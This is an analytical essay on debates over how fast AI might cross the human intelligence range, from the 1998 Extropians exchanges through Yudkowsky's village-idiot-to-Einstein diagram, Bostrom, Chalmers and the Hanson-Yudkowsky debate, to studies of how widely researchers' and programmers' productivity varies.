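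He made a similar case for programming. People have a visual cortex, so they can rotate a shape in their heads without knowing any geometry, but they have nothing like it for code. An AI could have what he called a "codic cortex" and perceive a program as directly as we perceive a chair. Since the AI would itself be a program, it would be especially good at improving itself, the one job that mattered for an intelligence explosion.

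This would be hard to dispute if an AI really had everything that people have, because it would match us at our best and beat us at everything computers already did well. But "human-equivalent" can also describe a machine that is worse than people at some kinds of thinking and makes up for it with speed and memory. Yudkowsky admitted that this second kind of machine might get stuck. More seems to have been thinking of something closer to it, or perhaps of an artificial person with no special advantages, so the two men were largely making forecasts about different machines.

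### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described when an AI would get stuck by relating three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's computing power. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from that power, which depends on how well its program is written. Power and efficiency together determine the AI's intelligence. Greater intelligence can in turn raise efficiency, because a more intelligent AI can write a better version of its own program.

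Power hardly changes in the short run. It rises over months as people build faster computers, and rises sharply only if the AI becomes intelligent enough to improve the technology. So at first, the AI's progress depends on the feedback loop between its intelligence and its efficiency.

Yudkowsky gave no numbers for the loop. In a simplified version, a gain of one unit in intelligence lets the AI improve its program enough to gain another g units, which lead to g² more, and so on. The total gain is 2 units if g is 0.5, 10 if g is 0.9, and 100 if g is 0.99. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

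Yudkowsky called the point where g is close to zero a bottleneck, and the point where it reaches 1 the "Transcend Point". He expected g to vary a great deal as the AI developed, so that it would progress through long halts and sudden leaps. The last halt would probably come before the AI could understand its own architecture, the overall plan of its program, because until then it could only tune what its programmers had given it. He cited EURISKO as a precedent. This program, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, discovered rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules, but could not program itself to work in new fields. After the last halt, Yudkowsky expected a "snap" that would begin below the human level and carry the AI rapidly past it.

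The amount of computing power would decide how far the AI jumped past the human level. If the first crude AI needed a hundred times the power of a human brain, and then learned to be as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of its computing power to match its old intelligence and could use the other 99% to go further. If instead its programmers were so skillful that it matched a person with a tenth of a brain's power, it would have no spare computing power. It might then stay at the human level for years while people built faster computers, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit.

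This second case means that even on Yudkowsky's own model, better programming could lead to a slower crossing, so the model by itself doesn't rule out More's forecast. Yudkowsky accepted this and said several times that More could be right. He preferred the fast case because of EURISKO and the design of an AI he had not built.

He was more confident on the mailing list. He wrote that with computing power equal to a brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He would need ten years if he had only the computing power of a large part of the 1998 internet. AI companies have since had more money than the Manhattan Project and far more computing power than the 1998 internet, and they took much longer than five years to get anywhere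 near superhuman scientific ability.

### Few big insights or many small ones

Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not a comparison with some other process of growth. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted on September 10, Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. A week later, Hanson listed possibly relevant processes, including the evolution of life, economic growth, the growth of cities, animal learning and scientific progress, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept. Yudkowsky had already written that "battling analogies" could never settle anything, and that the only useful debate was about a specific AI.

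In his comment for the symposium, Hanson offered evidence that gains in intelligence had not sped up later gains. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady rate. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Chip engineers had become smarter, he wrote, but "their design tasks got harder."

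He thought many people pictured an engineer who makes herself 1% smarter, then keeps doing it again, slightly faster each time. If the task never gets harder and the first round takes a month, she reaches infinite intelligence after 101 months. If each 1% is also 1% harder to find, every round takes a month and her intelligence grows 1% a month forever. The explosion therefore depends on whether the task gets harder by an amount too small to notice in any one round.

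The Flynn effect is the weakest of these examples. IQ is closer to a ranking than to an absolute measure, so it isn't clear what it would mean for scores to accelerate. The rise also didn't come from people redesigning their brains. Chip design is a much better example, because better computers did help to make better computers, and the pace of improvement stayed about the same.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a testable disagreement when they discussed the history of AI. Yudkowsky saw it as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that half a dozen big insights would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson thought this was plainly false, so AI must need many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. Even if a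 person could understand a big idea in an afternoon and still need years to build anything with it, those years would be spent largely on collecting the small insights Hanson had in mind.

This matters for the human range because it affects how large the steps in AI ability will be. If one insight can multiply a machine's ability many times over, the machine may skip the levels between an ordinary person and a genius. If ability comes from thousands of small insights, the machine will pass through every level, unless the insights begin to arrive very fast. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson replied that he would need to hear why the rate should increase that much.

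### Firms as superhuman minds

Sullivan's most original contribution was to argue that superhuman minds already existed. He wrote that he had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He argued that companies can make them anyway by using language, contracts and prices to combine people into something that can think thoughts too big for any member. A chief executive has only a human mind, but acts on a superhuman amount of prior work. Sullivan concluded that, for superhuman accomplishments, "the Singularity happened already". He thought that linking brains directly would transform what it is to be human, but that an economist watching from outside might see only a modest rise in output.

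This is a difficulty for Good's argument, and for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion to begin just above the level of the best individual. A machine slightly better than the best engineer is still far less capable than Boeing, and Boeing has not set off an intelligence explosion.

The comparison has limits, because a firm can't copy its best engineer, its members communicate slowly, and it has to train each new employee from the beginning, at great expense. Even a machine of quite ordinary ability might escape all of these restrictions. Sullivan showed that exceeding one human is not enough in itself, but did not show that the machine's other properties wouldn't matter.

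Michael Lorrey looked for superhuman minds at the other end of the scale. To some people alive today, Lorrey (1998) argued, the users of the early internet were already "superhumanly incomprehensible". He gave janitors and hunter-gatherers as his examples, in ruder terms. The Singularity was therefore a horizon. It recedes as people approach it and become able to see further, and nobody will ever reach it. (The science writer Damien Broderick replied that this must be why everyone else referred to them as geeks and nerds.)

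Lorrey's examples don't support his argument. Hunter-gatherers who find the internet baffling lack experience of it, and their children could grow up to run a server. The differences he described are in what people know, and most of them disappear within a generation of schooling. They are very little evidence of how far apart human minds are in ability, and no evidence about a mind that no amount of schooling would let us understand.

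Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see a horizon, but he defended his own word in a post of September 19. He argued that people had met all earlier horizons with the ordinary flexibility of the human mind, whereas the coming change would probably be more like going from a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) to a human. He added that we could describe a child as an improved embryo, but that would leave out most of what happened.

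### Whether anything could be to us as we are to goldfish

Vinge had compared humans to goldfish, placing minds on a line where each kind can't understand the kinds far above it. Hanson thought there was instead one great division, between minds that can handle abstract ideas in a general language, as ours can, and minds that can't, such as a goldfish's. He argued that a more capable mind might know a great deal that we don't but could explain the general idea to us, and that humanity as a whole can manage things too complex for any one person.

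If that is correct, our species has already crossed the large threshold, and there may be no second one just above the human range. Sullivan took a similar view. He compared the difference between us and a greater mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no reason to believe that a greater mind would differ from ours in that way.

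However, the memory comparison allows for a large practical difference. Sixteen megabytes is four thousand times as much as 4 kilobytes, and a program that needs all 16 megabytes will not run in any useful sense on the smaller machine. Yudkowsky had made this point in 1996, when he wrote that our brains might be able to simulate the thoughts of a greater mind, but only "through billions of years of labor", so it hardly mattered that the simulation was possible in principle. He had in mind a being that could take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture. The two sides were closer on this question than they sounded, because Hanson and Sullivan were arguing about what we could understand with enough time, while Yudkowsky was arguing about what we could understand in the time we would have.

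Hal Finney, a programmer, offered a compromise. He suggested that we might predict some things about superhuman minds in the same limited way that butterflies predict what people will do. Butterflies have no idea what people are, but they treat us as large animals to avoid, and that is usually good enough.

Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument". He still believed that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he had begun to take seriously a more moderate picture, similar to Sullivan's chief executive. The conscious part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, while a vast amount of unconscious work gave it extraordinarily good intuition.

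### How far hardware alone would go

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an argument for a short takeoff that does not depend on self-improvement. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) makes the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that the best supercomputers would reach that speed in 2015 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18. The American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018.

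Bostrom reasoned that once a human-level AI existed, people could speed it up by moving it to faster computers. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, the AI would think four times as fast as a person after three years and about a thousand times as fast after fifteen. The stage at which it was only a few times faster than a person would last a year or two. He also expected AIs to help with AI research, which would shorten these times.

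Bostrom's version avoids the question of difficulty because human engineers keep improving chips. But it leads only to weak superhumanity, which More had been willing to grant from the start, and the change would be slower than the one Vinge expected. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson complained that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years.

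The best reason to doubt that faster hardware would be enough came from a scenario Vinge invented for More and called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In this scenario, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount. If one doubling takes a system from 100 to 101, a computer a thousand times as powerful takes it only to 110. Vinge did not claim this was true, but he could imagine historians in 2050 using it to explain why nobody ever built a human-level machine.

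He also suggested how to tell which future was coming. He would bet on Murphy if programmers went on specifying every step of what their systems did, and on the Singularity if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology and, in ten or fifteen years, people were describing the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, took over much of AI research from about 2012, so the sign he described appeared at about the time he gave.

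On September 16 Vinge sent the list his ranking of the possibilities. He put a "very hard takeoff", meaning an extremely fast one, first. He put no Singularity at all second, on the grounds that people would never learn to manage complex software. He ranked gentler routes, such as people gradually merging with their computers, below both. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge had defended the speed mostly by analogy with past progress, as in his 1993 essay. People were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, and he thought it plausible that the speedup would make progress look like a vertical line compared with the human era. Hanson had hoped for a focused discussion of Vinge's concept and the analysis behind it, but half an hour after the ranking went out he gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was not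 willing to elaborate on or defend them.

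## 2006 to 2014: the scale that puts Einstein next to the village idiot

In 1998 Yudkowsky had treated the similarity of human minds as an awkward fact, since it might mean that machines would get stuck at our level too. By 2006 he was using it to argue that people underestimate what machines could become. He brought a diagram of this argument to the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford on May 13 that year. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also spoke there. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post about the conference, counts him among the "less hostile skeptics". Hofstadter said that the diagram seemed wrong to him, and that Einstein "should be way off on the right".

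Hofstadter was one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, and the remark left Yudkowsky speechless. He told the story two years later in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the essay that made the diagram famous.

### Where Einstein belongs

The essay opens with a line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein, Yudkowsky's labels for the bottom and top of the human range. He thinks intelligence looks like this in everyday life because we deal only with other people. He then draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein are next to each other, and the line continues far past Einstein.

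The essay also describes a rival scale that, according to the researcher Carl Shulman, some academics seemed to have in mind when they talked about enhancing humans. It places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein at equal intervals. A transhuman is a person improved by technology, so on this scale even improved people fall short of Einstein. Yudkowsky saw the same attitude in Hofstadter's remark.

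He defends his own version by pointing to anatomy. He writes that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". Chimps have all three structures too, though, so the list doesn't show that the gap between a chimp and the village idiot is any bigger. He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. That is probably true, but a chess beginner can't tell a strong club player from a world champion either, even though the champion would win nearly every game.

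Yudkowsky calls his line a scale of intelligence, but his evidence is about how brains are built. A reader suggested at the time that there might be two scales, one for how hard a mind is to design and another for what it can accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different, and that his claim was less obvious for the second. On a scale of contributions to physics, Einstein is far to the right, while the village idiot, the chimp and the mouse are all at zero. Yudkowsky objected that you can make the gap any size by picking a measure that favors Einstein, such as how often someone has discovered general relativity. He was right, but counting the parts of the brain is also a choice of measure, and it favors the village idiot.

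The scale also leaves space to the right of Einstein for smarter minds, and that needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky's examples of such minds come from science fiction, including a computer the size of Jupiter, and he admits that fiction isn't evidence. But he also argues that human brains are badly suited to science. They evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and they need trillions of firing synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 a month, but nobody has nearly that many.

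Neither example establishes much. A pocket calculator beats us at multiplication but is useless for physics, and the five-minute example leaves out the months of work that usually come before an insight. The 2011 web page *plenty of room above us* gives a better reason to expect that intelligence well above ours is possible. Human intelligence is limited partly by how slowly neurons fire and by the need for a baby's skull to fit through the birth canal, and neither limit applies to machines.

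### Why people share a design

Yudkowsky had argued more carefully that human brains are similar before he wrote the essay. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers biological machinery that needs ten genes to work. If half the population carries each gene, and the genes are independent, only one person in 1,024 has the whole set.

Natural selection can't do much to spread such a set of genes. A gene that is useful only with the other nine helps just the one person in 512 who has them. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve in stages, with each part becoming common before the next is useful. By the time the machinery works, nearly everybody has all of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of two robins, one of which may have smoother feathers than the other, though both have wings.

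This is a good reason to think that Einstein had no complicated mental organ that other people lack. It doesn't show how much the simpler differences matter. They could matter a lot, just as a blocked fuel line can stop a car without changing its design.

Yudkowsky also blamed psychologists' measure of general mental ability, called g, for making people think of Einstein when they hear the word "intelligence". Psychologists calculate g from the differences between people, so it leaves out everything that people have in common. He compared these differences to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". But g, like IQ, has no zero, so nobody can say whether the differences it measures are small or large compared with what people have in common.

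He was trying to correct a mistake about how much power intelligence gives. People who associate intelligence with professors may think it is less powerful than guns or money, forgetting that human intelligence produced both. His point hardly depends on how long a machine would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

### From distance to time

Most people who cite the diagram use it to make a forecast. Their argument has three steps:

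1. All people share one brain design, with small variations.
2. So the village idiot and Einstein are a short distance apart.
3. So an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will reach Einstein's soon afterward.

The essay contains the first two steps. Yudkowsky doesn't say how long an AI would take to move between any two points on the line. Readers and later writers added the third step.

He had come close to it in a later part of the 2006 chapter, where he imagined AI creeping up the scale past mice and chimpanzees while people went on calling it dumb, then passing both the village idiot and Einstein within about a month. He added that he did not find this exact scenario plausible, because he didn't expect a self-improving AI to progress at a slow, steady pace. He expected rapid progress mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and that reason would apply equally well if the human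 range were wide.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did endorse the third step. His book *Superintelligence* (2014, around p. 70) has its own version of the scale. He wrote there that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

In Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). He thought people tend to overestimate recalcitrance because they overlook progress below the human level. If a program went from a mouse's intelligence to a chimp's, most of us would still think it was stupid.

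Bostrom's forecast is compatible with a slow takeoff. By 2014, researchers had been working on AI for almost sixty years without matching the village idiot, so he would still have been right if a machine had needed another fifty years to get from that level to far beyond Einstein. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, gives his definitions as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

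Others stated the argument less cautiously. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) sums it up as the claim that AI "will probably cross this band of human capability in a blink", but rejects it, arguing that harmful mutations can leave people with similar brains far apart in ability. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander attributed an even more extreme version to Yudkowsky, in which an AI at the chimp's level in 2030 might, for all we know, match an ordinary person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance.

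### Thirty years to the village idiot and five more to Einstein

Alexander had already worked through the forecast with numbers. Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, supposes that computers are as smart as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year on a scale of intelligence. He tries this on two scales. One spreads people widely, with the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. The other follows what he calls an evolutionary and neuroscientific perspective, and puts the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. The last column of the table adds a version of Shulman's even spacing, in which each level is 30 points above the one before:

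| Level | Narrow human range | Wide human range | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 30 points, 2020 | 10 points, 2020 | 30 points, 2020 |
| Chimp | 60 points, 2035 | 30 points, 2030 | 60 points, 2035 |
| Village idiot | 90 points, 2050 | 60 points, 2045 | 90 points, 2050 |
| Average human | 98 points, 2054 | 100 points, 2065 | 120 points, 2065 |
| Einstein | 100 points, 2055 | 200 points, 2115 | 150 points, 2080 |
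| Village idiot to Einstein | 5 years | 70 years | 30 years |

(The FAQ's own dates for the wide scale are five years later from the chimp onward, because it allows 15 years for a gap of 20 points.)

Computers gain two points a year in every column, so the difference between 5 years and 70 comes entirely from how the levels are spaced. But two points don't represent the same amount of work in each column. To use any of these scales as a timetable, we have to assume that equal distances take equal effort, and people who argue over where to put Einstein disagree about that assumption.

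Alexander had a reason to prefer the narrow range. Evolution took about 50 million years and several major redesigns of the brain to get from the first ratlike animals to chimps, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from chimps to humans. Going from the average human to Einstein took no evolution, because Einstein was a product of ordinary variation.

These figures don't match the numbers on his scale, which has 30 points between the rat and the chimp and another 30 between the chimp and the village idiot, although the first step took evolution ten times as long. If the points did follow evolutionary time, a machine that took 15 years to get from rat to chimp would match a human 18 months later, and would equal Einstein at the same moment. But a machine that performs like an average person doesn't perform like Einstein, so engineers would still have to close that gap. They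 could copy evolution by building a huge number of slightly different machines in the hope that one turns out to be a genius, but this would be quick only if each machine were very cheap.

By 2017 Alexander had begun to doubt the narrow scale. One of his reasons was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. Chimps score five times as high as mice, and humans score only three times as high as chimps, so the mouse-to-chimp gap is larger as a ratio. But the chimp-to-human gap is larger as a difference, at 5 points compared with 2. He did not know which comparison to use, and facts about brains and bodies don't determine which is right.

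Alexander therefore took seriously the possibility that Hofstadter's picture was right. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale with mice at 10 and chimps at 20, the village idiot might be at 50, an average person at 100, and Einstein at 200. A machine gaining two points a year would go from mouse to village idiot in 20 years and then need 75 more to reach Einstein. He found it hard to believe that people could differ so much, but he could not find a better explanation for how slowly chess programs had improved.

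None of these timetables includes an intelligence explosion, since the machines gain two points a year both before and after they pass Einstein. On the narrow scale, they are ten points above him by 2060, the same distance that separates him from the village idiot, and Alexander calls them superintelligences. But the argument for the narrow scale was that ten points is a trivial distance. A ten-point lead over Einstein would be momentous only if small differences in design can produce large differences in what a mind achieves. In that case, the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is not trivial either, in the sense that Hofstadter probably cared about.

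### Chalmers's argument from better methods

There is a way to argue that machines will cross the human range fairly soon without saying anything about the similarity of human brains. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

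1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will eventually be AI++.

Chalmers makes each premise conditional on no "defeater" getting in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision by everyone to stop.

Chalmers defends the second premise, the one about the human range, by considering how people will make the first AI. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving them would not make them more intelligent. Copying a human brain isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers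 expects people either to build AI by programming or machine learning or, if they start by copying a brain, to learn enough from the copy to find an extendible method.

Chalmers writes that soon after making a human-level AI, people will make an even more intelligent one, "an AI+". By his own definitions, this doesn't follow, because a machine that starts level with the average person and improves a little is still less intelligent than many people. To become AI+, it has to surpass the most intelligent person, and how long that takes depends on how much development effort is needed to get there from the average. Chalmers allows decades, so his premise could hold even if the human range is fairly wide. Anyone who claims it will take days would need to show that the range is narrow.

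For the third premise, Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument and identifies the assumption it most depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, each generation can add the same percentage to the ability it inherits, and Good's explosion follows. The thesis fails if the gains keep shrinking from one generation to the next, or if more intelligent machines are not much better at design.

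Whether the thesis is true can depend on the scale we choose. If successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each is ten times as intelligent as its designer, and gains are proportional. If we instead record the logarithms of the same machines' scores, we get 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers replies that we should only use scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for AI++ to mean a machine far beyond us. This is reasonable, but the argument began with people's intuitions about where to put Einstein on the scale.

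He also offers a version that doesn't rely on intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that machines can use to create machines with more of it, and a second ability we care about that rises along with the first. This version depends only on whether machines become better than people at programming, so the general gap between the village idiot and Einstein doesn't matter.

### From chimp to human

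Chimps and humans differ much more in what they achieve than two humans do, and evolution produced this difference in a few million years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses this history to argue about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He compares an AI to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Whether the reaction grows or dies away depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Had k been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away.

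People who expect AI to fizzle out often argue that k is below 1 because each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record is evidence against this. Evolution took very roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another two million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken ten times as long.

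In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence may have been stronger during the second step, since cleverness may have been worth more to our ancestors once they had tools and some kind of language. That could have hidden an increase in difficulty. We also don't know that the two steps were equal gains in ability. Still, the record makes it hard to believe that further gains became rapidly harder to evolve just below the human level.

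All of this evidence is about the approach to the human range from below. It also poses a problem for the village idiot argument, because if minor changes to an ape's brain can produce a species that goes to the Moon, then minor differences between brains can matter enormously. We therefore can't infer that Einstein and the village idiot are close in ability because their brains are close in design. Yudkowsky could reply that the changes between chimps and humans were minor only compared with everything that came before them, and still far larger than the differences between any two people. That would support his ranking of the gaps in brain design, but it wouldn't show that a smaller gap in design means a smaller gap in ability.

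### Hanson's case for content and culture

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was crediting brain design with the effects of something else. The two resumed their argument in a long series of blog posts in 2008, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson argued that people outdid other animals because they could pass on what they learned, so useful knowledge built up until an ordinary person knew more than anyone could have worked out alone. He thought a single mind likewise gets most of its ability from the many facts, skills and methods it has picked up, and only a little from a clever overall design.

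Yudkowsky and Hanson even drew opposite lessons from the same program, EURISKO. Yudkowsky had argued that it stopped improving because it couldn't understand its own architecture. Hanson preferred the explanation given by the program's author, Douglas Lenat, who had decided that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat had then spent decades having people type common sense into a database called Cyc.

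The disagreement went back to their exchanges on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had described the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a sharp break caused by a fundamental improvement. Hanson answered that such breakthroughs had raised the growth rate without causing a sudden jump, since the number of Cro-Magnons didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because evolution had sharply increased intelligence, which then sped up the growth of culture and population.

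Later research on culture has helped Hanson's side. *Limits to Learning*, an essay drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes all evolved similar levels of intelligence on very different branches of the tree of life. Humans went far beyond them while remaining genetically very similar to other apes. We would expect this if a modest change in the brain let culture start to accumulate, and the accumulated culture produced the rest of the gap.

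But it had to be a change in the brain, because chimps raised in human homes do not learn to talk or read. So both men can be partly right, since the change in design was necessary but most of what it made possible took a very long time to arrive.

Hanson's account of human success is one more reason to doubt that a machine slightly smarter than Einstein would have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimps. But a machine that depends on content could gather it faster than people do. Lenat's staff had to enter facts by hand, and at that rate crossing the human range could take generations. A machine that could read would start with most of what humanity has written down. So Hanson's account doesn't by itself imply that AI will cross the human range slowly.

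Yudkowsky mainly answered, as he had to More in 1998, that people have never been able to redesign their own brains. They invented farming, science and computers, but went on thinking with the same neurons at the same speed. An AI could spend its gains on a larger or faster brain, or on better algorithms, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. In the opposing view, which he attributed to Hanson with some caution, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. Improvements would come from the whole world's research. Growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work, and the world economy might eventually double every year, or every month. Hanson was also predicting an enormous acceleration, but he didn't think one machine would produce it all by improving itself.

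## 2015: how much people differ in achievement, and why similar brains allow it

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about why humans outdid the apes, but they said much less about how much humans differ from one another. Katja Grace, who led the research project AI Impacts, took up that question in January 2015. She thought people differed widely in performance, so the human range was not narrow in the sense that most of us care about. She also thought the tiny differences in design between people were poor evidence about how much development effort a machine would need.

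Grace compares the range of human performance with the space below it. AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks goes down to zero, since a person in a coma can do nothing, and that there seem to be people at every level between that and world champion. But by that reasoning every machine ever built was already within the human range, so it is more useful to compare ordinary people with the best. Grace cites laboratories whose top researchers produce at least ten times as much as the least productive, programmers who reportedly differ tenfold, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. She also notes that game programs took decades to go from beginner to champion.

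If a mediocre researcher produces one unit of work and the best produces ten, nine tenths of the scale lies above the mediocre researcher. Grace therefore suggested that the range between mediocrity and genius is many times larger than the range below mediocrity. She added that differences this large might not be common, and that learning and character might explain much of them.

The Putnam competition is a six-hour exam for undergraduates with 12 very hard problems, so it favors the best people much as counting contributions to physics favors Einstein. A third of the entrants, most of whom are good at mathematics, scored zero, as a chimp would. The same students would all score near 100% on a test of simple addition. The Putnam is useful for predicting when machines will do original mathematics, but it doesn't measure how far people are from chimps.

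### Eight steps to a published paper

The figure for researchers comes from a 1957 paper by William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, who counted the publications and patents of staff at several laboratories and university departments. Output followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve, so most researchers published little and a few published a great deal. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, describes the paper.

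*An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case in which more than a third of the professional staff published nothing over four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers. The ratio of the highest output to the lowest is infinite, so a figure like "ten times" depends on who we leave out.

Shockley suggested several explanations. In the best known, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. The chance of a paper is the product of the eight chances, so small advantages multiply:

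| Compared with the average researcher at every hurdle | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| Half as good | 1/256 |
| 10% worse | 0.43 times |
| 10% better | 2.1 times |
| One third better | 10 times |
| 50% better | 1.5⁸, or about 26 times |

A researcher who never clears one of the hurdles publishes nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

The large multiples are possible only when the work is hard. Nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time, so a person can be 50% better than average at a hurdle only if the average researcher clears it two thirds of the time or less. The average researcher would clear eight such hurdles at most 4% of the time. If the average researcher cleared each hurdle 90% of the time, they would clear all eight 43% of the time, and a researcher who never failed would produce only 2.3 times as much.

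The model could reconcile Grace with Yudkowsky, because it allows people to be quite close together in every basic ability and still very far apart in what they achieve. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, considers evidence that the psychologist David Wechsler collected in 1935 on human abilities measured on scales with a true zero. Excluding extreme cases, the best people are often only two or three times as good as the worst. If each of Shockley's eight abilities had a twofold range, someone at the top of all eight would produce 256 times as much as someone at the bottom.

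On this model, a machine somewhat better than people at every step would far outproduce any person. A machine that did seven of the eight steps superbly but couldn't do the last would produce nothing by itself. When its builders fixed that step, it might go from useless to superhuman, skipping the levels in between. In practice the jump would be smaller, because people could do the missing step for the machine in the meantime, just as scientists who write badly find co-authors.

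### From 28 times to four

The belief that programmers differ enormously goes back to an experiment in the 1960s by Grant and Sackman, who had 12 professionals debug their own programs. They reported that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest, 170 hours compared with 6. Prechelt (1999) reexamined their raw data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. Grant and Sackman had pooled two groups, one working directly at a terminal and the other waiting two hours for each result. The largest ratio within either group was 14. Some of the slowest people had also used assembly language, which is slower to write in, instead of the recommended language. Without them, the ratio was 9.5.

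Comparing the slowest person with the fastest is a poor method, since the ratio tends to grow with the number of people tested. Prechelt collected data from 61 experiments with a total of 614 people, and compared the typical member of the slowest quarter with the typical member of the fastest quarter. The slower person usually took two to three times as long.

Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* is a more recent attempt, with four groups of developers and 21 tasks. Everyone in a group worked alone on the same tasks. On average, a developer better than 90% of the group was about four times as productive as one better than only 10%.

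Some of that was chance. In the largest group, 494 developers did the same ten tasks, so Jørgensen could check whether the same people were fast every time. After adjusting for task difficulty, about 37% of the variance came from developers doing better on some tasks than on others. Removing that variance would lower this group's ratio from about 4.5 to about 3.3, if productivity is lognormal.

Whom to count matters as much here as it did in Shockley's laboratories. On the hardest task in one group, only 15 of 100 developers produced an acceptable solution. The ratio among those 15 was 1.26, but it would have been infinite if Jørgensen had counted the other 85 as producing nothing.

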